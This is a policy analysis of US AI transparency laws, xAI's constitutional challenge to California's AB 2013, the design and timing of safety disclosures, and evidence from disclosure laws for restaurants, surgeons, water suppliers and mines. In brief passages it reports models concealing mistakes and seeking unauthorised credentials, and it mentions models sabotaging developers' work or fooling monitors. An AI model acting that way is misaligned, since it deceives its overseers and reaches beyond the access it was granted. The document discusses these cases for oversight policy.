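Publication could also make developers race. Charnock and colleagues suggest that if a company reported that it had moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same.

### Redaction, summaries and controlled access

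Lawmakers can protect sensitive details without giving up disclosure, but each method gives somebody the chance to hide more than necessary.

| Method | What the public still learns | How it can be abused |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction with reasons | The rest of the document and the kind of information removed | The developer calls an embarrassing result a security risk |
| Public summary | The general finding | The developer makes it too vague to show whether the result was good or bad |
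| Delayed publication | Everything, but later | The developer waits until nobody uses the model |
| Confidential filing | Only what officials release | The developer moves harmless material out of public view, or officials ignore a warning |
| Access for vetted researchers | The researchers' conclusions, if they may publish them | The developer chooses friendly researchers or ends access after criticism |

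Redaction at least lets readers see that something is missing. Under SB 53 the developer decides what to remove, and "trade secret" or "public safety" could describe almost any paragraph about a dangerous model. The developer must keep the unredacted text for five years, but this is useful only if somebody compares the two versions. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to see unredacted documents, which should discourage the worst abuses.

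A good summary gives readers the information they need without revealing what rivals want. For example, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report the average share of their internal computing that went to models used for sensitive work, such as AI research, in the month before publication. Readers would see a major change, such as a rise from 20% to 60%, without learning how many chips the company owns. Fixing the period prevents developers from picking a month that makes them look good.

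Confidential filing protects sensitive information the most, but it depends on the officials who receive the documents. It also puts several companies' secrets in one place, where a single leak or break-in could expose them all. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may still be reluctant to send regulators evidence of weak safety practices. That reluctance doesn't justify withholding the evidence, because the filing is meant to reveal weak practices.

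Vetted researchers can examine material that no developer would publish. Charnock and colleagues report that METR has compared the risks from internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, after each company let it examine its strongest internal models. But the companies gave this access voluntarily, and a confidentiality agreement can stop a researcher from telling the public about problems she finds.

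The most convincing arrangement combines two of these methods: a public summary and a full version for a reader the developer cannot choose or dismiss. Existing state laws provide only parts of this. California's officials receive summaries of internal risks, not full test records, and in Illinois the developer will choose its own auditor.

### When a state can make a company speak

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies share this protection. When a company challenges a disclosure law, the court has to decide how strict a test to apply, and its choice can decide the case. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests:

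- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual starting point when a law dictates what somebody must say. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Laws rarely survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny**, from the *Central Hudson* case of 1980, applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test**, from 1985, also applies to commercial speech and is the easiest to pass. A state may require purely factual and uncontroversial information if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and does not impose an undue burden.

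In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court upheld a rule requiring lawyers who advertised that they charged no fee unless they won to say whether clients who lost would still owe court costs. Companies that oppose disclosure laws argue that the easy test from that case applies only when the state is correcting a misleading advertisement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has read it more broadly. In 2019 it upheld a city's rule that shops must warn customers about radiation from phones carried in a pocket.

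*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the test harder to use. California had required clinics that oppose abortion to tell patients about state services that included abortion, and the Supreme Court held that abortion was not an "uncontroversial" subject. The Ninth Circuit has since applied the same idea to block compulsory cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger.

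In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court considered a California law that required social media platforms to report how their terms of service defined and dealt with certain topics. The list, quoted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*, included hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The judges thought a company's existing terms might count as commercial speech, but that explaining its position on these topics would reveal its opinions on political disputes. They applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reports.

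The Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that required online services to report the risks their products posed to children and what they were doing about those risks. The court held that the requirement made businesses give opinions about harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be distinguishing, without saying so, between disclosures that explain how a product works, which they tend to allow, and disclosures that imply the product is harmful.

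### Forced disclosure as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and a trade secret can be property. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned test data that a pesticide maker had given to federal regulators. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data would be a taking if the company had submitted them while the law promised secrecy, but not if it had submitted them later, when the law warned that the government might publish them.

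A developer that trained a model in 2022 therefore has a better claim than one that trains a model in 2027, because the earlier developer did not know that California would require a summary of its data.

Supporters of AB 2013 often compare its summaries to the ingredient labels on food. xAI can answer with *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which it has cited in court. In that case, a federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state each brand's ingredient list, which the state could publish. But that law required companies to list every additive in order of quantity, while AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary.

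### xAI's suit against AB 2013

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, made three claims in its suit, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*: that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, that it compels the company to speak, and that its terms are unconstitutionally vague. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law while the case continued. To get one, it had to show that it would probably win.

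Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026. He accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" qualify as trade secrets but found xAI's complaint too general and abstract, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI must identify a secret to prove that the law would expose it. That difficulty only partly excuses the lack of detail, because courts can let companies submit such evidence under seal.

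The judge also rejected the vagueness claim at this stage. xAI had objected that the law does not define "dataset", though the company used the word throughout its own complaint.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), xAI argued that California's real aim was to influence what its models say by exposing supposed bias in their data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and that the law itself did not require companies to discuss bias. He held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Someone with a medical question, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

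But he applied intermediate scrutiny rather than the more lenient *Zauderer* test, because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once both sides had produced evidence, although it had not shown that it was likely to win.

Much may then depend on how useful the summaries are. xAI's complaint, as quoted by the National Law Review, claims that customers are "far more interested" in how a product performs than in technical details of its data. The company also claims that the same details would be valuable to rivals. Both claims can be true, because an expert can learn more from a dataset's name than an ordinary customer can. California says the summaries are too general to reveal a secret, but it must also show that they are specific enough to help consumers. A very vague summary would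 weaken the takings claim but strengthen the free speech claim.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California replied in July that the law requires only factual information about a product, and that xAI had not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Supporting the state, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, argued that companies often have to disclose facts they would prefer to hide, such as a drug's side effects. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which campaigns for free speech, also took California's side and asked for a relaxed test for accurate product information.

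The two sides also disagree about an earlier ruling on drug prices. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that requires drug makers to report how they set their prices. The industry asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision, and xAI supported that request in its *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026). xAI argues that if a state can demand any information that reduces the gap between what buyers and sellers know, it could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs disclose how many hours its junior bankers work. The industry also asked the Court to decide whether companies in "highly regulated" industries lose any reasonable expectation of keeping their trade secrets, according to SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*. The part of the Oregon ruling about regulated industries may help California less,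 because AI developers faced far less regulation than drug makers when they trained their earlier models.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and mentioned their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Judge Danielle Forrest raised xAI's strongest point when she asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

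As of 28 November the court had not published a decision, according to Popular AI. The court is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief. The lower court has paused the rest of the case, and developers must still comply with AB 2013.

### How far the reasoning would reach SB 53

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad free speech ruling for xAI could also threaten SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois. A ruling on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do them less harm. Sokhansanj calls SB 53's redaction clause a "safety valve" against takings claims. The law also gives developers fair warning because it applies to new releases.

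A win for California on AB 2013 would not guarantee that SB 53 survives a challenge. AB 2013 mostly requires facts about the past, such as whether a developer bought its data, while SB 53 also requires large developers to assess what might go wrong. The table applies the earlier rulings to SB 53's main duties.

| SB 53 duty | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Plain facts about a product and its terms of use | Little, unless xAI wins a very broad ruling |
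| Published safety framework | The developer sets its own policy in its own words | The state chooses the topics, as it did in *X Corp.* |
| Public summary of catastrophic risks | The developer may conclude that the risk is low | It requires an opinion about a disputed danger, like the blocked reports on children |
| Confidential risk summaries | The developer does not have to address the public | Compelled reports to the government can still raise free speech questions |
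| Ban on false statements | Misleading commercial speech has little protection | A developer may argue that its safety policy is not commercial speech |

Public risk summaries look the most vulnerable. The ruling on children's safety gives some support to Perault's doubts about compelled predictions. Judge Bernal's reasoning also fits these summaries less well than training data, because he relied on what consumers need to know to choose a product, and catastrophic risks fall mostly on other people.

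California would still have good answers. SB 53 deals with dangers such as mass-casualty weapons, not political opinions, and it doesn't require companies to judge anybody's speech, as the laws on social media and children did. It also doesn't make developers repeat the state's own warning, which was the problem with the acrylamide and glyphosate warnings. The Ninth Circuit's decision on climate disclosure may help too, since climate change, like a mass-casualty weapon, harms many people who are not the company's customers.

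Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to require facts rather than judgements and to connect those facts to a product. For safety documents, this would favour requiring developers to report which tests they ran, how many attempts they allowed and what the scores were, rather than their opinion of how dangerous the model is. Such facts would also be easier for outsiders to check, although some might need redaction.

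### State burdens on interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not favour its own businesses over those of other states or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. In an executive order of December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department's task force to challenge state AI laws on this ground, among others. xAI did not make this argument against AB 2013.

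Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a state law that treats local and outside companies alike is valid unless its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat. Those farmers had to rebuild their barns or stop selling in California.

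SB 53 and AB 2013 apply to developers wherever they are based, and publishing a document costs a frontier developer far less, relative to its size, than new barns cost a farmer. A challenge on this ground therefore seems unlikely to succeed at present. It would have a better chance if states imposed conflicting duties, for instance if one required developers to publish a test result that another required them to keep secret.

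## What the documents should contain and when they are due

Even if the courts let states require developers to disclose facts about their AI models, legislators must still decide which facts, in what form and by what date. Supporters of mandatory publication disagree about all three. In their Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and others count the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risks for years.

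### The case for a common form

Model documents have no agreed layout. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38.

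Most of the 947 names probably come from the Hugging Face cards, which describe models of every size, including many that no frontier law would cover. But the five frontier developers also wrote about different things. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 had the most extensive safety tests, including tests for deception and for help with biological weapons. Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 added studies of the model's inner workings and welfare. Meta discussed Llama 4's environmental footprint, and xAI concentrated on which requests Grok 4.1 refuses and how well it resists attack. A reader comparing all five on one risk might find that some documents barely mentioned it.

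Mamirov and colleagues propose a core of 20 to 30 fields for every high-impact model, including its intended use, the exact names of the tests, general types of training data and known areas of risk. Developers would publish these in a machine-readable file as well as in an ordinary document. Researchers could then use software to compare hundreds of models or see what changed between two versions. An empty field would also be easier to notice than a missing test in a long system card.

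A common form makes scoring easy, but the scores depend heavily on what the form covers. In the Atlas study, three language models judged how fully public sources covered each item, at a total cost of less than $3 for 50 models. xAI and Anthropic both scored about 80%. In the 2025 Stanford-led transparency index, xAI scored 14 out of 100 and Anthropic 46. The Atlas awards 45% of its marks for safety tests and critical risks, while the index has many more questions about data, computing power and what happens after release.

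The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bipartisan bill of March 2026, would let the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers report to it and what they publish, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). Developers would have to publish at least the size and origin of the training data, known risks, version history and a summary of test results, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The bill would thus require some facts that companies have recently stopped disclosing. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the dataset size for several of their largest systems.

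### Why equal scores can hide unequal models

Suppose two system cards each report that a model completed 40% of the same set of simulated cyberattacks. The first developer gave its model one attempt at each task. The second allowed ten attempts and counted a task as complete if any of them worked. If the tasks are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the second model's chance of success on a single attempt, p, satisfies

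1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.4

so p is about 5%. With one attempt per task, the first model would score 40% and the second 5%. If the tasks vary in difficulty, the second model's single-attempt score could be anywhere between 5% and 40%. A common form with a field for "cyberattack score" would put the two figures side by side and make the comparison look sound.

Developers' conclusions can be as hard to compare as their scores. In their spring 2025 warnings about biological weapons, OpenAI estimated how close its models were to a danger threshold, while Anthropic said only that it could not rule out a need for stronger safeguards. Readers cannot tell from these statements which company's model was more dangerous.

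Proposed standards for reporting dangerous abilities therefore ask for the method as well as the result. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, covers five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each one, a developer's framework would have to explain:

- how the developer tests for the risk, and why those tests are sufficient
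- which test results or behaviour would oblige it to respond
- at what point it would notify federal authorities

The developer would then publish the test results in a system card when it released the model. Readers would know in advance what result the developer considered dangerous, which would have helped with the two statements of 2025.

The blueprint doesn't specify the finer details. To compare the two models in the cyberattack example, a reader would also need to know how many attempts each model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. Developers could report all of this without using the same test, although some details might help attackers.

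Requiring all developers to use the same test would make comparison easier still, but the test might not stay useful for long. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers report scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two public tests of AI research and programming skills, but concede that both may soon be too easy for the best models.

### What a form would freeze

The Atlas form shows how quickly a list of fields can become outdated. The form, which dates from December 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, child safety and privacy, but has no item for automated AI research or for models that a company uses internally. Eight months later, ARI singled out automated research as the one risk that needed its own reporting programme. If a legislature had copied the form into a statute, the statute would already need amending.

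A fixed form can also become the most that anyone publishes. OpenAI tested GPT-5 for deception and Anthropic studied Claude's welfare without being asked, but a lawyer could reasonably advise against publishing an awkward result that no field required. Making developers easier to compare may even weaken standards, because a developer can point to a rival with worse practices to argue that its own are good enough. Charnock and colleagues raise this possibility for documents about internal governance.

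It seems most practical to require a short list of fixed fields and an open section for everything else, and to let an agency revise the list without a new law. The EU's Model Documentation Form provides the fixed fields, but the public does not see the completed forms.

### The trouble with release day

SB 53 ties the public report to a model's release. Anthropic's proposed federal rule would do the same and would also require a new system card when a developer adds a substantial new capability to an existing model. The advantages of this timing are that customers get the document when they are choosing a model, anyone can see whether it is late, and the leading developers already publish at release.

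A deadline after release leaves a period when the model is available but its documentation may not be. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a federal bill unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would protect developers from some lawsuits in exchange for disclosures due 30 days after release. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose team advised on the bill and tentatively endorsed it, warned that 30 days could be too long in a crisis, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*.

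Other supporters of disclosure object to release-day deadlines altogether. Companies are usually in a hurry to launch, so if a document is the last thing holding up a release, most people in the company care more about finishing it than improving it. Suppose a thorough test of whether a model can help with biological weapons takes six weeks and the launch is four weeks away. A developer that must publish on launch day can postpone the launch, report on an unfinished test, or choose a quicker test. Only postponing costs it sales, and SB 53 permits all three as long as the company reports honestly what it did.

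The deadline also comes too late for some dangers. Thieves can steal a model's weights, and a model can sabotage its developer's work, months before any customer sees it. A company that never released its most capable model would never have to publish a report on it, which gives companies a slight incentive to keep models secret. An earlier deadline, before the company's own staff start using a model, would solve this problem but create a worse rush. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic allowed 24 hours for alignment tests before it gave staff wide access to Claude Mythos Preview. Companies would also resist publishing documents about products they had not announced.

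### Calendars and triggers

Securities law offers a reporting schedule that does not depend on product launches. American public companies file reports at regular intervals and an extra one, Form 8-K, soon after certain important events. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding AI incidents to the events that require a Form 8-K and adding a section on AI risks to the annual report. ARI would adapt this system to the automation of AI research, with quarterly filings and another within four business days of discovering a material change.

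The choice of deadline can delay disclosure by months. Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 1 February 2027 that a new internal model can do most of the company's research engineering without supervision, and releases the model on 20 April. Under a release-day rule, outsiders would learn about the model after 78 days. With a quarterly filing due on 31 March, officials would learn about it after 58 days. Under ARI's four-day rule, officials would know by Friday 5 February, although the public might still have to wait.

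| Report is due | Main advantage | What it can miss | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release day | Customers can read it before they choose | Models used only inside the company | Shorten the tests to protect the launch |
| Every quarter | It covers internal models and is easy to enforce | Changes since the last report | Repeat last quarter's text |
| After a material change | Officials hear quickly about a new danger | Changes the developer does not notice | Decide that the change is immaterial |
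| When a model reaches a capability threshold | It concentrates on dangerous models | Abilities for which nobody set a threshold | Set the threshold too high or avoid the test |

AI capabilities can change substantially within a quarter. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that models' cybersecurity capabilities double every five months. At that rate, they would grow by about half between one quarterly report and the next.

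Charnock and colleagues would have developers report after any significant change in how they use models internally, or every 90 days, whichever came first. To define a significant change, they discuss a proposal by Delaney and others based on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough for a particular use. A developer would report whenever something invalidated its last published safety case, and a bigger change would require a longer report. If nothing had changed, a quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the previous one, which might reduce the "bureaucratic sludge" that the Reason Foundation fears. Charnock and colleagues admit that changes may be frequent, so this system could bring back the rushed reports it was meant to prevent.

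ARI's blueprint would require system cards at release, regular risk reports afterwards and prompt notice of material changes. That seems better than setting a single deadline, since customers need a document about the product and officials need to know what is happening inside the company.

### What to report about internal models

Both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice require some information about internal use, but neither specifies in detail what a developer should disclose. Charnock and colleagues tried to do so in April 2026. They focus on models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, creating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's core systems. These include models that customers can also use.

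They sort the proposed disclosures into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Developers would explain, for example, how their internal models relate to public ones, how long models work without human direction, whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors, and which staff have access. Recognising that a long list has costs, they give priority to four questions:

- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond?
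- How do the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to its internal models?
- What share of changes to the system for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

Only the answer to the last question is a number, and it could mislead. An engineer who approves 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, yet the company could truthfully report that an expert had reviewed all of them. ARI's blueprint addresses this by also requiring developers to report whether reviewers' workload allows real assessment and whether they can step in before a change takes effect.

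Charnock and colleagues considered putting the answers in system cards, which would be convenient for developers, but they prefer a separate periodic report because a card about one released model could omit unrelated internal work. They did not estimate the cost but expect most of it to come from setting up the first report.

### AI used to build AI

Automated research has become the main reason for wanting these reports. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a human mainly reviews and approves. About 30,000 AI agents were working inside the company at any time. The same week, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which its models behaved in unexpected or worrying ways, such as concealing mistakes and seeking unauthorised credentials,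 according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*.

OpenAI and Anthropic both published their reports voluntarily, and neither tied its report to a new model. But the companies chose different subjects, so readers cannot tell from the reports whether OpenAI had automated more of its research than Anthropic, or whether Anthropic had fewer incidents. OpenAI noted that no industry-wide standard existed.

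DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that ARI proposed a framework in October that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. ARI had described how such a duty might work in its August blueprint. The duty would apply to developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model above the 10^26 threshold and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their quarterly filings would centre on figures that an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates of the hours of human labour that models had replaced would be supplementary.

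ARI gives three reasons for treating this risk separately. Automated research could speed up every other danger, human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, and experts disagree about whether AI that improves AI will accelerate or stall. The companies hold the evidence that could settle this last question. The filings would be confidential except for public summaries of safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish an aggregate report each year.

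Even good figures might be hard to interpret. OpenAI points out that coding and experiments are easy to measure, but the tasks AI cannot do will take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If coding and experiments took half of a research team's time and AI made them ten times faster, the whole project would take 55% as long, so research would be about 1.8 times faster. A filing that reported only the tenfold gain would greatly exaggerate the change.

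The proposal came while the federal government was deciding what to require. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, and it has 120 days to make recommendations. Its head, Jay Clayton, has made incident reporting a priority and is considering a mandatory system, according to MeriTalk's *AI Cop on the Beat* report (2026).

### When a duty to report discourages testing

Charnock and colleagues worry that a company that must publish what it finds about its internal governance may prefer not to investigate. The same concern applies equally to tests of models.

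Suppose a test costs $1 million and is worth $5 million to the company on average, because the company can fix the problems it finds before they cause harm. The company would run the test. Now suppose there is a 20% chance of an alarming result, and that publishing such a result would cost the company $50 million in lost sales and lawsuits. The duty to publish adds an expected cost of $10 million, so running the test would lose the company $6 million on average. With the other numbers unchanged, the company does better not to test whenever publishing an alarming result would cost it more than $20 million.

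SB 53 limits this problem only somewhat, because a large developer must run the tests it has promised in its framework but can promise fewer. Developers also have other reasons to test, including liability if a model causes harm. It would be difficult to find out how often a disclosure law has discouraged testing, since a test that nobody ran leaves no results.

One remedy is to protect developers that disclose bad news. Under ARI's blueprint, the government could not penalise a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and a developer that corrected its own errors in good faith would be protected. Customers could still leave, and injured people could still sue. The RISE Act would go further by offering protection from some lawsuits, but a company could decline the offer and keep its information secret. Kokotajlo fears that this option would limit the gains in the riskiest cases.

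Confidential reports would also reduce the cost. If only officials saw the alarming result in the example, and this cut the company's loss from $50 million to $10 million, the test would again be worth running. Charnock and colleagues expect confidential reviews to make companies more open with evaluators. But the public would not learn about the danger unless officials told them.

The other approach is to give developers more reason to test for risks. A standard form could require a developer to write "not tested" beside each risk it had not examined, so that customers and journalists could ask why. Legislators could also require certain tests outright. ARI's blueprint would have government teams test the models themselves and inspect developers' safety practices, partly to discover whether a developer had failed to run its evaluations. An examiner can fault a developer for skipping a test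 only if some rule required it, so ARI would have the government set minimum testing requirements.

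## What disclosure laws have done in other industries

Lawmakers in the United States have required restaurants, surgeons, water suppliers and mine owners to publish facts about their own safety, and economists have measured the results. Violations of drinking-water standards fell by about a third after a disclosure law for water suppliers, but the sickest heart patients fared worse after one for surgeons.

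Comparing the years before and after a law can mislead because other things change at the same time, so researchers usually compare the change among businesses the law covers with the change among similar businesses it does not. Their results depend heavily on whether the two groups are similar, as a dispute about restaurants in Los Angeles shows.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene grade on a standard card in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

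In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied 13,544 of these restaurants and estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not depend on its score before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A took in 5% more than it would have with a B. Higher scores might only mean that inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital admissions for food-borne illness, which fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

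Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have adopted restaurant grades since the Los Angeles hospital result, according to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified. The researchers had believed the result too. While planning an experiment with restaurant grades around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions vary so much from year to year that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They went back to the Los Angeles figures, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories had to report by law.

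The longer record shows one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which apparently came mainly from a single egg ranch. The outbreak struck Southern California in the years before restaurant grading and was fading when grading began. In 1998 the rate of reported salmonella fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues repeated the original analysis as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998, they found almost the same "effect" there.

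In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. This is possible, since a restaurant chain might clean up all its kitchens at once. But the end of the salmonella outbreak seems the better explanation for most of the fall, because salmonella had begun to decline before the grades existed and egg producers had introduced testing and vaccination.

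This doesn't prove that the grades failed. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader noted that sounder methods could miss even a substantial effect, because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions. They also did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. But without the hospital result, nobody can rule out that lenient inspectors produced part of the rise in scores.

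Later evidence from San Francisco supports the claim that customers react. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review website Yelp, found that posting hygiene scores on the site reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning reduced it by a further 9%, and restaurants that received a warning were less likely to receive a second.

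The Los Angeles study offers less support for compulsory disclosure. Every inspected restaurant received a card, but restaurants in some cities could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie found only small differences in hygiene between voluntary and compulsory display. One explanation is that a standard card was enough to make restaurants disclose voluntarily. Another is that restaurants in the voluntary cities expected a mandate soon, as most of those cities adopted one within a year.

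### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and later by surgeon. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Supporters expected that patients would choose better surgeons and that poor surgeons would improve.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared the two states with the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. Earlier studies had looked only at patients who had the operation and reported dramatic improvements. This study also followed about 1.77 million elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. A hospital can turn down a candidate for a planned operation, but it has little control over who arrives with a heart attack.

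The study found that surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. Relative to the trend elsewhere, bypass patients in the two states had needed 4–5% less hospital care in the year before their operation, but heart attack patients as a whole had not become healthier. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all of the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital in the year before their heart attack.

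Among sicker patients, the rate of return to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4%, and the rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point from 5.5%. One version of the analysis also showed more deaths among them, but another did not. Outcomes improved slightly for healthier patients, and hospital spending rose by 3–4%.

A surgeon can lower the death rate on a report card by turning away sicker patients, even if more people die as a result. Suppose a surgeon operates on 80 healthier patients, who each have a 1% risk of dying, and 20 sicker ones, who each have a 10% risk. On average, 2.8 of the 100 die. If the surgeon turns away ten of the sicker patients, an average of 1.8 of the remaining 90 die, and the death rate falls from 2.8% to 2%. But if those ten each face a 20% risk without surgery, one more person dies on average than before. Adjusting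 the rates for patients' health reduces this incentive, but a surgeon examining a patient can see warning signs that aren't in the database. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

The cards did some of what supporters had hoped. More of the severely ill heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably provided better care. The study's main weakness is that it ends in 1994, too early to show whether surgeons and hospitals improved over the longer term. It also covers only two states, so an unrelated change in heart care there could have distorted the results.

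### Drinking-water reports

Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers a yearly report listing contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report. Smaller suppliers could publish it locally instead, and the smallest could provide it on request.

In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied data from 1990 to 2003 on 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts. The larger suppliers had broken the rules about once every two years. In their summary of the results, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they write that mailing water quality reports to customers reduced these suppliers' violations by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

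*Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2023) used national records from more than 46,000 water systems between 1990 and 2001 and matched suppliers with similar histories. Health violations fell by about 33% after disclosure, and the reduction lasted for at least the first four years. How the reports were delivered made little clear difference, which is surprising if they worked because customers read them.

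Households can't easily switch to another water company. Bennear and Olmstead thought that suppliers in Massachusetts had probably feared political complaints. They doubted that the reports had taught suppliers anything, because suppliers already had to monitor their water and report violations to the state. But nationally, suppliers responded much the same whatever their customers' income, race or politics, so Baker and colleagues now think it more likely that compiling the reports led suppliers to improve their own procedures. They could not test this directly. If they are right, a disclosure law can change conduct even if hardly anyone reads the documents.

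The figures have a serious weakness, because suppliers take their own water samples. Earlier research in Massachusetts found that some timed or chose samples to avoid finding a violation, and checking for this nationally would have meant collecting paper files on every system. Part of the 33% may therefore be violations that suppliers avoided detecting. State agencies also failed to report about a quarter of health violations to the federal database. However, Baker and colleagues found no sign that suppliers had exchanged one kind of violation for another by adding extra disinfectant, which kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer.

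### Mines, factories and investors

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US securities regulator to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public, so the law changed where they appeared and who was likely to notice them.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016) compared mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13%, while output per worker fell slightly. Share prices and mutual funds' holdings suggested that investors had become more aware of safety. The comparison could mislead if something else, such as publicity after an accident, put pressure on the companies that had to disclose at the same time.

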